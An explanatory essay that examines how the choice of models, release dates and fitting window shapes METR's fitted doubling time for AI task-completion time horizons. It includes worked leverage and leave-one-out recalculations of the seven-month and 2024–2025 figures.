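# How model selection and release dates affect the fitted growth of AI time horizons

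## How a doubling time is fitted to a list of model releases

METR, a research non-profit, tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and plotted it for models going back to 2019. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a rising straight line, which means that the time horizon grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months. The plot is now often cited in arguments about the speed of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the long-running, regular doubling of the number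 of transistors on a chip.

Fitting a doubling time takes two calculations. The first estimates each model's time horizon from its successes and failures on a set of tasks. The second fits a straight line to those time horizons against the models' release dates. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, point out that the first calculation doesn't use release dates. The choice of models and dates therefore affects the doubling time through the second calculation, which usually has only ten to twenty data points.

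### From task attempts to a time horizon

To measure how long its tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times their attempts. The first task set, TH1, had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes three seconds, and one of the long ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on a logarithmic scale that gives one very slow expert less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. For TH1.1, the larger set of January 2026 with 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian report that a typical task has about four human attempts and that 29% of the lengths are expert estimates.

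The AI model then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight attempts per task; the current number is six, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page on which the organisation posts its measurements. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Through these results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

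p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, H is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half for any k. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and k = 1, the curve predicts 80% success on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Real curves are similar, since Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

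The fit picks the H and k that make the observed results most probable. Tasks come in families of similar problems, and each task gets a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so that a puzzle with twenty variants doesn't dominate the result. In a 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR explains that it fits each model independently. Adding or removing a model therefore doesn't change any other model's horizon.

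"Half the time" is an average over different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was estimated at the time to be 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can run unattended, since models usually finish a task several times faster than the human expert.

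Individual horizon estimates have wide error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. For a doubling time, the size of such errors matters less than whether all the models share them. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, which would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) supports this. Carrying the uncertainty about human times through both calculations changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The post does not test for the bias that would arise if METR's stronger experts took the harder tasks, in which case the error would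 grow with task length and the slope would also be wrong.

Errors that mainly affect the newest models also change the slope of the fitted line. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. METR estimates that other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%, because the best models are near the upper end of the task set, where there are few tasks to constrain the curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement in a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but a fit confined to the years in which models crossed that range may show fast doublings that required comparatively little improvement.

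### From time horizons to a doubling time

In the second calculation each model is one point, with its release date as x and the logarithm of its time horizon as y. Kwa and colleagues fit the line y = a + bx by ordinary least squares, the method that chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points. The slope is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Sₓₓ, with Sₓₓ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average release date, ȳ the average log horizon, and Sₓₓ a measure of how widely the dates spread.

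A horizon doubles when its natural logarithm rises by ln 2, about 0.693. If the fitted line rises by b per day, the doubling time is ln 2 / b days. If the logarithms, and therefore b, are in base 2, a rise of one unit is one doubling and the doubling time is 1/b days. A doubling time of seven months corresponds to about 1.7 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

The doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope, so equal changes in slope change the doubling time by unequal numbers of days. A slope of 2 doublings a year gives a doubling time of 183 days. Raising the slope to 2.5 shortens the doubling time by 37 days, to 146, while lowering the slope to 1.5 lengthens it by 60 days, to 243.

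Fitting a straight line to log horizon is a choice, and the long record supports it well. Horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues report that the exponential has an R² of at least 0.96, meaning that the line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon. They found that linear and hyperbolic growth fit poorly, and they avoided curves with more parameters because a dozen points are too few to constrain them. Ordinary least squares gives every model the same weight, however precisely METR could measure its horizon. Kwa and colleagues tried a weighted version and found that it made little difference.

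### Which date, and which models

METR's fit dates each model to the day "the lab first publicly announced the frontier model" (Kwa et al.). Most models are announced and made available at about the same time, but o3 was not, and analysts have disagreed about its date. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest versions still available and plotted them at the originals' dates.

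One could instead date a model by the end of its training, which is often months before release, but developers seldom publish that date. If the gap between training and release were the same for every model, using the earlier date would shift all the points left by the same amount and leave the slope unchanged. The doubling time can change only if the gap differs between models, and those differences matter most for the earliest and latest models.

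A doubling time is usually fitted to "frontier models", a term with two meanings. In the looser sense, a frontier model is among the most capable when it comes out, with no fixed cut-off. METR used this sense when it moved to its larger task set and left out some models because they were "far from the capability frontier" at release and so unlikely to change the trend. In the stricter sense, a frontier model is state of the art at release, meaning that its measured horizon beats that of every earlier release. Of the 33 models for which METR had horizons on its first task set, it classed only 17 as state of the art.

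The strict rule makes a model's place on the list depend on the same noisy measurement used to fit the line, even though it looks more objective. On the first task set, o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, with an interval from 48 to 165. Claude Opus 4 followed in May with 86 minutes and an interval from 44 to 144. The strict rule includes o3 and excludes Claude Opus 4 because of an eight-minute difference. It also excludes Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 122 minutes, because the earlier GPT-5 reached 138. All these models were tested on the same tasks, so their errors partly cancel in a comparison and the ranking is more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest, but a slightly different set of tasks could still reverse it. The rule also favours lucky measurements, because a model that scores too high gets onto the list and then raises the threshold for later models.

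Either rule can select only from models whose time horizons have been measured. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and says that it sometimes skips releases for lack of capacity. In May 2026, the list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### How far one model can move the slope

Statisticians have a standard way to work out how much a fitted line owes to each of its points. It starts with leverage, which depends on the dates alone:

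hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Sₓₓ

In a list of n models, a model released on the average date has the minimum leverage, 1/n. Leverage grows with the square of the distance from that date and can approach 1, in which case the line has to pass almost exactly through the model's point, wherever that point lies. The leverages of all the models add up to 2 because two numbers, a and b, define the line.

Leverage is only the capacity to move the slope. What a model does with it depends also on its residual eᵢ, the vertical gap between its point and the fitted line. If one removes model i and fits the line again, the slope changes from b to b₍₋ᵢ₎, and the difference is

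b − b₍₋ᵢ₎ = (xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ / [Sₓₓ(1 − hᵢ)]

Repeating this for every model in turn is a leave-one-out test. The numerator is a product, so the difference is zero if either factor is zero, and a model must be both far from the average date and off the line to move the slope. A model that is off the line but in the middle of the date range raises or lowers the whole line without tilting it. A model at the far end of the range also leaves the slope unchanged if it falls on the line fitted to the others.

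In an invented example, five models come out a year apart. The time horizon quadruples each year over the first four, from 1 minute to 64. At that pace, the fifth model, E, would reach 256 minutes, but it reaches 512. The line fitted to all five points has a slope of 2.2 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 166 days.

| Model | Release (year) | Horizon (minutes) | Leverage | Residual (doublings) | Doubling time without it (days) |
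|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 159 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 166 |
| C | 2 | 16 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 166 |
| D | 3 | 64 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 162 |
| E | 4 | 512 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 183 |

D and E miss the line by the same amount, but removing D shifts the doubling time by 4 days and removing E shifts it by 17. C also misses the line, but removing it has no effect because it sits at the average date. E's horizon is a full doubling above what the other four models imply, but E pulls the line towards itself, so its residual is only 0.4 doublings. Dividing by the term 1 − hᵢ in the formula corrects for this. For E that term is also 0.4, so the result is one full doubling. A is on the old trend, but removing it still changes the doubling time by 7 days, because without A at the early end the line follows E more closely.

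The R² of this line is 0.99. Even with a fit this close, a single release can change the doubling time by a tenth, because R² mostly reflects the total rise across the points.

Shortening the window, the span of release dates whose models enter the fit, gives each end point more influence on the fitted doubling time. If an analyst keeps only C, D and E, the spread Sₓₓ drops from 10 to 2 and the doubling time falls to 146 days. Without E it would be 183 again, so E now shortens the doubling time by 37 days, compared with 17 in the longer window. Testing whether growth has recently sped up requires a short window, so the result will depend on a handful of models.

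Leave-one-out tests can also miss the influence of a group of releases when none of them seems to matter on its own. Suppose a rival company releases a sixth model on the same day as E, also with a horizon of 512 minutes. The doubling time for all six is 162 days. Removing either E or the new model raises it only to 166 days, but removing both raises it to 183. New AI models often arrive in such clusters.

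### What the published interval covers

METR publishes its doubling times with a confidence interval. Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 207 days in the current version of their paper, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times and repeating the calculation each time. METR draws task families from the original list, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It computes new horizons from each redraw and fits a new line to them. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the doubling times form the interval.

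The slope can have an error of roughly 19% even when single horizons are uncertain by a factor of two, because the choice of tasks moves all the models' horizons together. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a good deal in difficulty for AI. If a redraw of the tasks happens to include easier ones, every model's horizon rises, and the line shifts upwards more than it tilts. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than the horizon of any particular model.

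However, all 10,000 rounds use the same models at the same dates. METR describes its intervals as the likelihood of reaching the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks. The intervals don't measure how the estimate would change with a different set of releases. In the invented example, METR could use a hundred times as many tasks and shrink the interval to almost nothing, but removing E would still change the doubling time by 17 days.

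One can resample the models instead. Kwa and colleagues do so in a separate sensitivity analysis of when AI will reach a horizon of one working month, but the interval around their headline doubling time does not include this resampling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits its own lines to METR's horizons and resamples the models 10,000 times. Its bands reflect variation among the selected models but leave out the uncertainty from METR's tasks.

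Redrawing models is cruder than redrawing tasks. With a dozen models on the list, about 35% of the redraws will by chance leave out the newest one, while others include it two or three times, and the band combines the lines fitted to all of them. The method also treats releases as independent draws from a larger pool. They aren't, because companies build on their previous models and time their launches against one another, and under the strict frontier rule a model qualifies only by beating its predecessors. Redrawing either tasks or models also doesn't change a release date, add a model that METR never measured, or switch from one frontier rule to the other. To see how those choices affect the doubling time, an analyst has to change them by hand and fit the line again.

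## Which models set the seven-month figure of March 2025

METR announced the seven-month doubling time on 19 March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described six years of consistent exponential growth in time horizons. If that growth continued, in under five years AI agents could complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The first version of the accompanying paper put the doubling time at 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. Kwa and colleagues later added OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and the current version gives 207 days.

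The paper's first version gives the number of models as 13 in one place and 11 in others. The main fit almost certainly used 11, because fitting 11 published horizons reproduces the doubling time to within a day or so. Eight of these models came out between March 2023 and February 2025. The other three, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, are the only points for the four years before March 2023. A point's leverage grows with its distance from the average release date, so these three could in principle determine most of the slope.

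### How METR measured the oldest models

Kwa and colleagues first studied nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only the longer tasks in TH1. Most of those tasks come from HCAST, a set of tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Only two of the nine models were from 2023, and the error bars were very wide. Restricting the fit to 2024 models cut the doubling time from about six months to about three, so Kwa and colleagues judged that an extrapolation from these data wouldn't be robust and extended the record further back instead.

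Measuring the oldest models required much easier tasks, because GPT-3 fails every task in HCAST and GPT-3.5 solves about 1%. METR therefore wrote 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. GPT-2 solved 40% of these, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. METR wrote the tasks before running any model on them, so it could not have picked tasks that put the old models on the trend line.

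The three oldest horizons depend almost entirely on these short tasks and are less reliable than the later ones. GPT-2 can't take in enough text to work with METR's agent software, so the researchers gave it a zero on every longer task without testing it. This is reasonable, given that the far more capable GPT-3 scored zero on those tasks. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. This affects the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, though Kwa and colleagues say it doesn't meaningfully change their results.

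GPT-3.5's horizon is hard to estimate because it falls in a range where METR has few tasks. METR's short tasks are concentrated between 2 and 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. GPT-3.5 solves nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second, so its horizon lies somewhere in between. The published value is 36 seconds.

The points for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also come from substitutes for the withdrawn originals. METR ran davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and gave them the originals' release dates of May 2020 and March 2022. Kwa and colleagues justify this by noting that OpenAI advertises the substitutes as equivalent in performance. If the substitutes are better than the originals, their points are too high for their dates, which makes the fitted line too flat and the doubling time too long.

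### METR's checks on the doubling time

Kwa and colleagues checked whether the trend depends on the old models by fitting a line only to models from 2023 onwards, without the short tasks. In the first version of the paper, this gave a doubling time of 191 days. They considered the difference from 212 days to be within the margin of error and concluded that the recent trend, extended backwards, agrees with the longer one. The 191-day estimate is useful evidence because it does not depend on the oldest models, the substitutes or the short tasks. However, it covers only about two years.

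The paper's sensitivity analysis figure shows how much each of several sources of uncertainty changes the forecast date of a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours. For each source, Kwa and colleagues changed the data at random 10,000 times and recomputed the date. In separate rows, they resampled the tasks, the runs and the models, and in others they varied the statistical settings or added random errors to the human completion times. They concluded that tasks and runs contribute most of the uncertainty. They also cautioned that the figure leaves out their larger concerns, that the trend may change in future or may not carry over to real work.

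The forecast horizon is roughly eight doublings beyond o1's 39 minutes, so each day added to the doubling time delays the forecast date by about eight days. The row for redrawing the models therefore reflects uncertainty about the slope, but it doesn't show which models matter. A random redraw of eleven models leaves out both GPT-2 and GPT-3 about 11% of the time, and the row's figure combines these cases with all the others. Separating them requires removing particular models and refitting the line.

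### The fit with each model removed

The table below gives the results of such a recalculation, which uses METR's published horizons and least-squares method but was not done by METR. The exact release dates come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data. The last column gives the doubling time for the other ten models.

| Model | Release date | Horizon | Leverage | Residual (doublings) | Doubling time without it (days) |
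|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 Feb 2019 | 2 s | 0.55 | +0.3 | 204 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 9 s | 0.31 | +0.2 | 208 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 Mar 2022 | 36 s | 0.12 | −0.9 | 215 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | 0.09 | +0.6 | 211 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6 Nov 2023 | 8.56 min | 0.10 | +0.1 | 211 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 Mar 2024 | 6.42 min | 0.11 | −0.9 | 209 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.17 min | 0.12 | −0.7 | 209 |
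| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 18.22 min | 0.12 | +0.1 | 212 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 22 Oct 2024 | 28.98 min | 0.15 | +0.2 | 212 |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | 39.21 min | 0.16 | +0.4 | 214 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 59 min | 0.18 | +0.6 | 216 |

A fit to all eleven models gives a doubling time of 211 days, one day less than METR's figure. The doubling time stays between 204 and 216 days when any single model is left out, so no one release is responsible for the seven-month result.

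GPT-2 has by far the most leverage of the eleven models, 0.55 out of a maximum of 1, but removing it shortens the doubling time by only 7 days because it lies close to the trend of the other ten. A line fitted to those ten and extended back to February 2019 predicts a horizon of 1.3 seconds, and METR measured 2 seconds. The difference is about 0.6 doublings, while the full list spans almost eleven. If METR had measured 10 seconds, GPT-2's high leverage would have seriously distorted the fit.

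Claude 3 Opus lies 0.9 doublings below the line, much farther from it than GPT-2, but has little effect on the fitted doubling time because it came out less than a year after the average release date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the largest effect among the recent models. It is the newest on the list and lies above the line, so leaving it out lengthens the doubling time by 4 days.

GPT-2's leverage also makes the fit sensitive to the rounding of its horizon, which is 2 seconds in the paper and 2.4 in *AI Doubling Rate*. Changing only this value to 2.4 would raise the doubling time from 211 to 215 days, a larger change than most of the other models cause when removed individually. Taking every horizon from the course page gives 214 days.

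The usual regression formula, which estimates uncertainty from the models' scatter around the line, gives a 95% interval of 188 to 241 days. METR's interval, which comes from redrawing tasks and runs, is somewhat wider, at 171 to 249 days. The formula's interval is only a rough guide because it treats the models' deviations as independent, which they aren't. Still, it is consistent with METR's conclusion that, for the full six years, the limited set of tasks contributes more to the uncertainty than the limited set of models.

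### Removing the old models together

The leave-one-out results make the doubling time look more stable than it is, because when either GPT-2 or GPT-3 is removed, the other still constrains the early end of the fitted line. The next table shows the fits with the oldest models removed cumulatively. Its last column repeats each fit with o3 added, using the 94-minute time horizon that METR measured on its first task set and o3's release date in April 2025.

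| Models left out | Doubling time, March 2025 list (days) | Doubling time with o3 added (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211 | 206 |
| GPT-2 | 204 | 197 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 180 | 171 |
| GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 199 | 179 |
| Those three and GPT-4 (March 2023) | 146 | 136 |

Removing GPT-2 alone shortens the doubling time by 7 days, and removing GPT-3 alone shortens it by 3 days. Removing both shortens it by 31 days. The forecast date for a one-month time horizon, extrapolated from o1, would then be about eight months earlier.

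Removing GPT-3.5 as well raises the doubling time again, from 180 to 199 days. GPT-3.5 lies well below the line, but this hardly matters while GPT-2 and GPT-3 are on the list. Without them, GPT-3.5 becomes the earliest point, with a leverage of 0.64, and pulls the start of the line down, which makes the line steeper. The result without any of the three, 199 days, is therefore close to 211 partly because two changes offset each other.

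GPT-3.5 is also the model whose horizon METR could measure least well, because its horizon falls in the gap between the short and long tasks. If its true horizon were two minutes instead of 36 seconds, the doubling time would rise from 211 to 218 days on the full list, and from 180 to 235 days on the list without GPT-2 and GPT-3. Dropping the two oldest models because of doubts about their measurement therefore makes the fit depend more on a model whose measurement is at least as doubtful.

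With all three removed, the slope fitted to the remaining eight models is very imprecise. Their release dates span less than two years, and the spread Sₓₓ is a fourteenth of its value for the full list. The models lie about as far from their line as before, but the regression formula's 95% interval for the doubling time widens to 135–380 days. R² drops from 0.97 to 0.81, even though the slope barely changes, because the remaining models cover far fewer doublings.

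The March 2023 GPT-4 has the highest leverage in this shorter list, at 0.61. Removing it cuts the doubling time from 199 to 146 days, while removing Claude 3.7 Sonnet raises it to 224. On the full list, removing the same GPT-4 changes the result by less than a day. METR's conclusion about tasks and runs therefore doesn't extend to fits that start in 2023, which depend heavily on the choice of models.

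Adding o3 has the same uneven effect. In the recalculation, it shortens the doubling time by 5 days for the full period and by 20 days for the period since 2023. METR's figures changed similarly between the first version of the paper and the current one, from 212 to 207 days for the full period and from 191 to 172 days for models since 2023 on the longer tasks.

### If the old horizons are wrong

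Including the old models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, is also risky because a measurement error that shifted all three in the same direction would change the slope of the fitted line. Doubling their horizons, with every other value unchanged, would lengthen the doubling time from 211 to 241 days, and halving them would shorten it to 188. Either change is larger than the effect of removing any single model.

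The way METR timed its human workers could produce such an error. METR's own staff did the short tasks on a web page that timed them only from seeing a question to picking an answer, so the times include little besides reading and deciding. The HCAST times come from contractors who worked in the same environment as the AI agents. On HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR found that the contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The same amount of work therefore counts as more human time on the HCAST tasks than on the short ones. If METR had timed the short tasks the way it timed HCAST, the old models' horizons would probably be longer and the growth since 2019 slower. The overhead also affects GPT-4 and the models that followed it, whose horizons fall among the shorter HCAST tasks, but it is a smaller share of the time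 on tasks that take hours.

The substitutes would instead lengthen the fitted doubling time if they are better than the models they replaced. If the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had only half the measured horizons, the doubling time would be 199 days. OpenAI advertises the substitutes as equivalent to the originals, so a twofold difference is a generous assumption, and the substitution is unlikely to have distorted the figure by more than a couple of weeks.

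METR's fit without the short tasks is the best check against all of these errors. It gives a doubling time of 191 days, only 10% below the full-period figure, so faulty measurements of the old models are unlikely to have created the trend. But any fit to the models since 2023 is so imprecise that the true doubling times could still differ by several months.

### Do GPT-2 and GPT-3 belong to the same trend?

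Some critics also object that GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest models, come from a different era of AI development, so even perfect measurements of them would be little evidence about progress today. The success of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 changed how much money and effort companies put into language models, and developers later began to train models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no such training. On METR's tasks they answer single questions, while later models write programs, run them and correct their own mistakes. According to this view, if one straight line fits both the early and the later models, that is a coincidence.

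METR suggests that training models to act as agents may explain faster growth since 2024. A line fitted from 2019 to 2025 averages over any such change of pace. If growth did speed up after ChatGPT, the seven-month figure would still be correct for the six years as a whole, but it would understate current growth.

But the March 2025 data give little support for excluding the old models. These models lie close to the trend of the later ones, and the difference between 211 and 199 days is tiny compared with the uncertainty of the shorter fit. Starting in 2023 also makes the fit depend heavily on the part of the scale where a doubling of the horizon reflects the least added difficulty. Six of the eight remaining models have horizons between 5 and 29 minutes, inside the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

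Soon after o3 came out, one forum commenter reported a much larger effect. Removing GPT-2 and GPT-3 seemed to produce a cleaner trend, with a doubling time of about 130 days. The published horizons don't reproduce this. With o3 included and only those two models removed, the doubling time is 171 days. Removing GPT-3.5 as well makes it 179 days, or 174 if o3 is given the 110-minute horizon in the current version of the paper. The trend is only slightly cleaner, with the typical distance of a model from the line falling from 0.64 doublings to 0.59.

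The commenter didn't list the models behind the 130 days, but a few plausible choices can be tested. METR had also measured four other OpenAI models: two updates of GPT-4 from early 2024, o1-preview and o4-mini. Adding them to the list that starts in 2023 gives 162 days. Dating o3 to December 2024, when OpenAI first announced it, takes only 3 or 4 days off the results. A later starting point makes a much bigger difference. Dropping the March 2023 GPT-4 from the list with o3 gives 136 days, or 126 with the four extra models. The commenter's figure therefore probably comes from a list that starts after that GPT-4. That model was released several months after ChatGPT, so it belongs to the new era by the commenter's own reasoning.

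The data available at the time could not have ruled out 130 days either. For the models from March 2023 to o3, the regression formula gives a 95% interval from 129 to 289 days around the central estimate of 179.

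## The six models behind the claimed speedup of 2024–2025

The claim that growth had recently sped up began with METR's paper. Its first version gives a doubling time of 104 days for models released in 2024, about half the 212 days for the full six years. Kwa and colleagues noted that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run trend. The gap remained when they gave models partial credit on tasks with graded scores, but they found the gap hard to distinguish from noise. They had "much lower" confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because only six models came out in that span, and they left a formal test for a change of slope to future work.

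In its launch post, METR estimated that the faster 2024–2025 trend would bring a one-month time horizon forward by about two and a half years. On the six-year trend, its central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. On the 2024–2025 trend, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same gap. The eight doublings from o1 in December 2024 to a one-month horizon would end in July 2029 at 212 days each, and in March 2027 at 104 days each.

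Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act as agents was more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it. But they acknowledged that the gains of 2024–2025 could be a one-time boost from easy improvements, after which growth would slow again.

### A close fit to six points

METR's published horizons can be used to check the 104-day figure. The recalculation used for the list of eleven models gives 107 days for the five models from 2024. Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, gives 112 days. The table shows how much each of the six models contributes to the 112-day result.

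| Model | Leverage | Residual (doublings) | Doubling time without it (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | −0.1 | 118 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −0.2 | 117 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.21 | +0.4 | 107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.20 | 0.0 | 112 |
| o1 | 0.28 | 0.0 | 113 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.53 | −0.1 | 107 |

The doubling time stays between 107 and 118 days whichever model is left out. The two models with the most leverage, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie close to the fitted line.

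The usual regression formula gives a 95% interval of 89 to 151 days for the 2024–2025 doubling time, which excludes seven months. The interval is this narrow only because the six models happen to lie very close to their fitted line, at a typical distance of 0.25 doublings. The typical distance for all eleven models is about 0.6 doublings, and six points are too few to show that the scatter really was smaller in 2024. Assuming the larger scatter widens the interval to roughly 75 to 220 days, which includes seven months.

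### Moving the start by eight weeks

A fit "since 2024" leaves out the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, eight weeks before the year began. Including it raises the doubling time by 34 days, from 112 to 146, while removing any one of the six models changes the doubling time by at most 6 days. A one-month horizon is eight doublings away, so the longer doubling time moves its forecast date from May 2027 to February 2028.

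The next table shows what happens as the window opens later and later. Every fit ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| First model in the window | Number of models | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval from the regression formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8 | 199 | 135–380 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 7 | 146 | 101–259 |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 6 | 112 | 89–151 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 118 | 82–209 |
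| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4 | 146 | 108–227 |

The start of 2024 gives the shortest doubling time of any starting point on METR's list, 112 days. With a later starting point, the doubling time rises to 146 days. If growth had become faster and stayed faster, doubling times should be similar for all starting points that exclude the slow period.

The sequence of horizons explains this. GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes in November 2023, Claude 3 Opus had 6.4 minutes in March 2024, and GPT-4o had 9.2 minutes in May, so the best measured horizon barely rose over those six months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then came out 38 days after GPT-4o with twice its horizon. A window that starts in January 2024 begins with Claude 3 Opus, the lowest of the first three, and includes the whole jump. Starting in November 2023 adds more of the flat period, and starting in June 2024 leaves out the jump. The four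 models from June 2024 onwards lie almost exactly on a line with a doubling time of 146 days, so the 112-day figure partly reflects one sudden rise in mid-2024.

The leave-one-out test doesn't detect this problem because it only removes models that are already in the window. The line fitted to the six models, extended back to November 2023, predicts a horizon of 3.3 minutes for that month's GPT-4. METR measured 8.56 minutes, which is 1.4 doublings higher. All six models are much closer to the line. The November GPT-4 also came out four months before the earliest of them, so it has a leverage of 0.52 when added to the fit. Adding it lowers the slope from 3.3 doublings a year to 2.5.

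Starting in January 2024 would be defensible if AI development had changed then. METR's proposed cause, training models to act as agents, has no precise date, so it gives no reason to prefer January 2024 to November 2023. Kwa and colleagues had also noticed the fast growth among the 2024 models earlier, in their exploratory work. When an analyst picks a starting year because growth after it looks fast, the ordinary regression interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the window had been fixed in advance.

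METR may also have overestimated the November GPT-4's horizon. METR's interval for that model on the first task set runs from 4 to 16 minutes. With a horizon of 4 minutes, the seven-model fit would give a doubling time of 117 days, and the two starting points would nearly agree. With 16 minutes, it would give 182 days. These are extreme cases, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift the other models' horizons too. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimate for the November GPT-4 fell to 3.6 minutes, but GPT-4o's also fell, from about 9 minutes to 5 or 6. Replacing only the GPT-4 value would therefore exaggerate how well that model fits the 2024 line.

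The first version of METR's paper (Kwa and colleagues) gives 104 days for "2024 models", and the current version gives 143. The 143-day figure is far from what the five 2024 models produce and close to the 146 days for a list that starts with the November GPT-4. A different starting point is a likely explanation for the change, although the paper doesn't list the models behind either number.

### Claude 3 Opus and the strict frontier rule

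The November GPT-4 can affect a fit to models released since 2024, because the strict frontier rule also compares each model with earlier releases. The rule removes Claude 3 Opus because its time horizon of 6.42 minutes is shorter than the November GPT-4's 8.56 minutes. Fitting the five remaining models gives a doubling time of 118 days, only 6 days longer than with Claude 3 Opus, but the regression formula's interval is now 82 to 209 days.

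Excluding Claude 3 Opus seems sound, because it also had a shorter horizon than the November GPT-4 on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems. GPT-4o's horizon was only 37 seconds longer than the November GPT-4's. If METR had measured it as 7% shorter, the rule would have excluded GPT-4o too. The window since 2024 would then have started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the doubling time would have been 146 days.

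The strict rule, which excludes Claude 3 Opus, also makes the starting date more important. Under this rule, the doubling time is 118 days if the window starts in January and 160 days if it starts eight weeks earlier, which adds the November GPT-4. That is a difference of 42 days, compared with 34 without the strict rule. Claude 3 Opus was a low point early in the window, and without it the flat stretch from November to May has only two models, with about the same time horizon.

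### A second benchmark with even faster growth

METR had some outside evidence for fast growth from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from large open-source projects with estimates of how long an engineer would need to fix each one. Kwa and colleagues computed horizons for six models on it and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days on their own tasks.

Kwa and colleagues suspected that the time estimates made the growth look too fast. The estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which shortens the times for easy problems much more than for hard ones. Weak models mostly solve the easy problems, so their horizons come out too short and the fitted line too steep. The researchers had contractors attempt four problems rated at under 15 minutes, which the horizon calculation had counted as 3.9 minutes long. The contractors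 took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two attempts at problems rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, about as long as expected.

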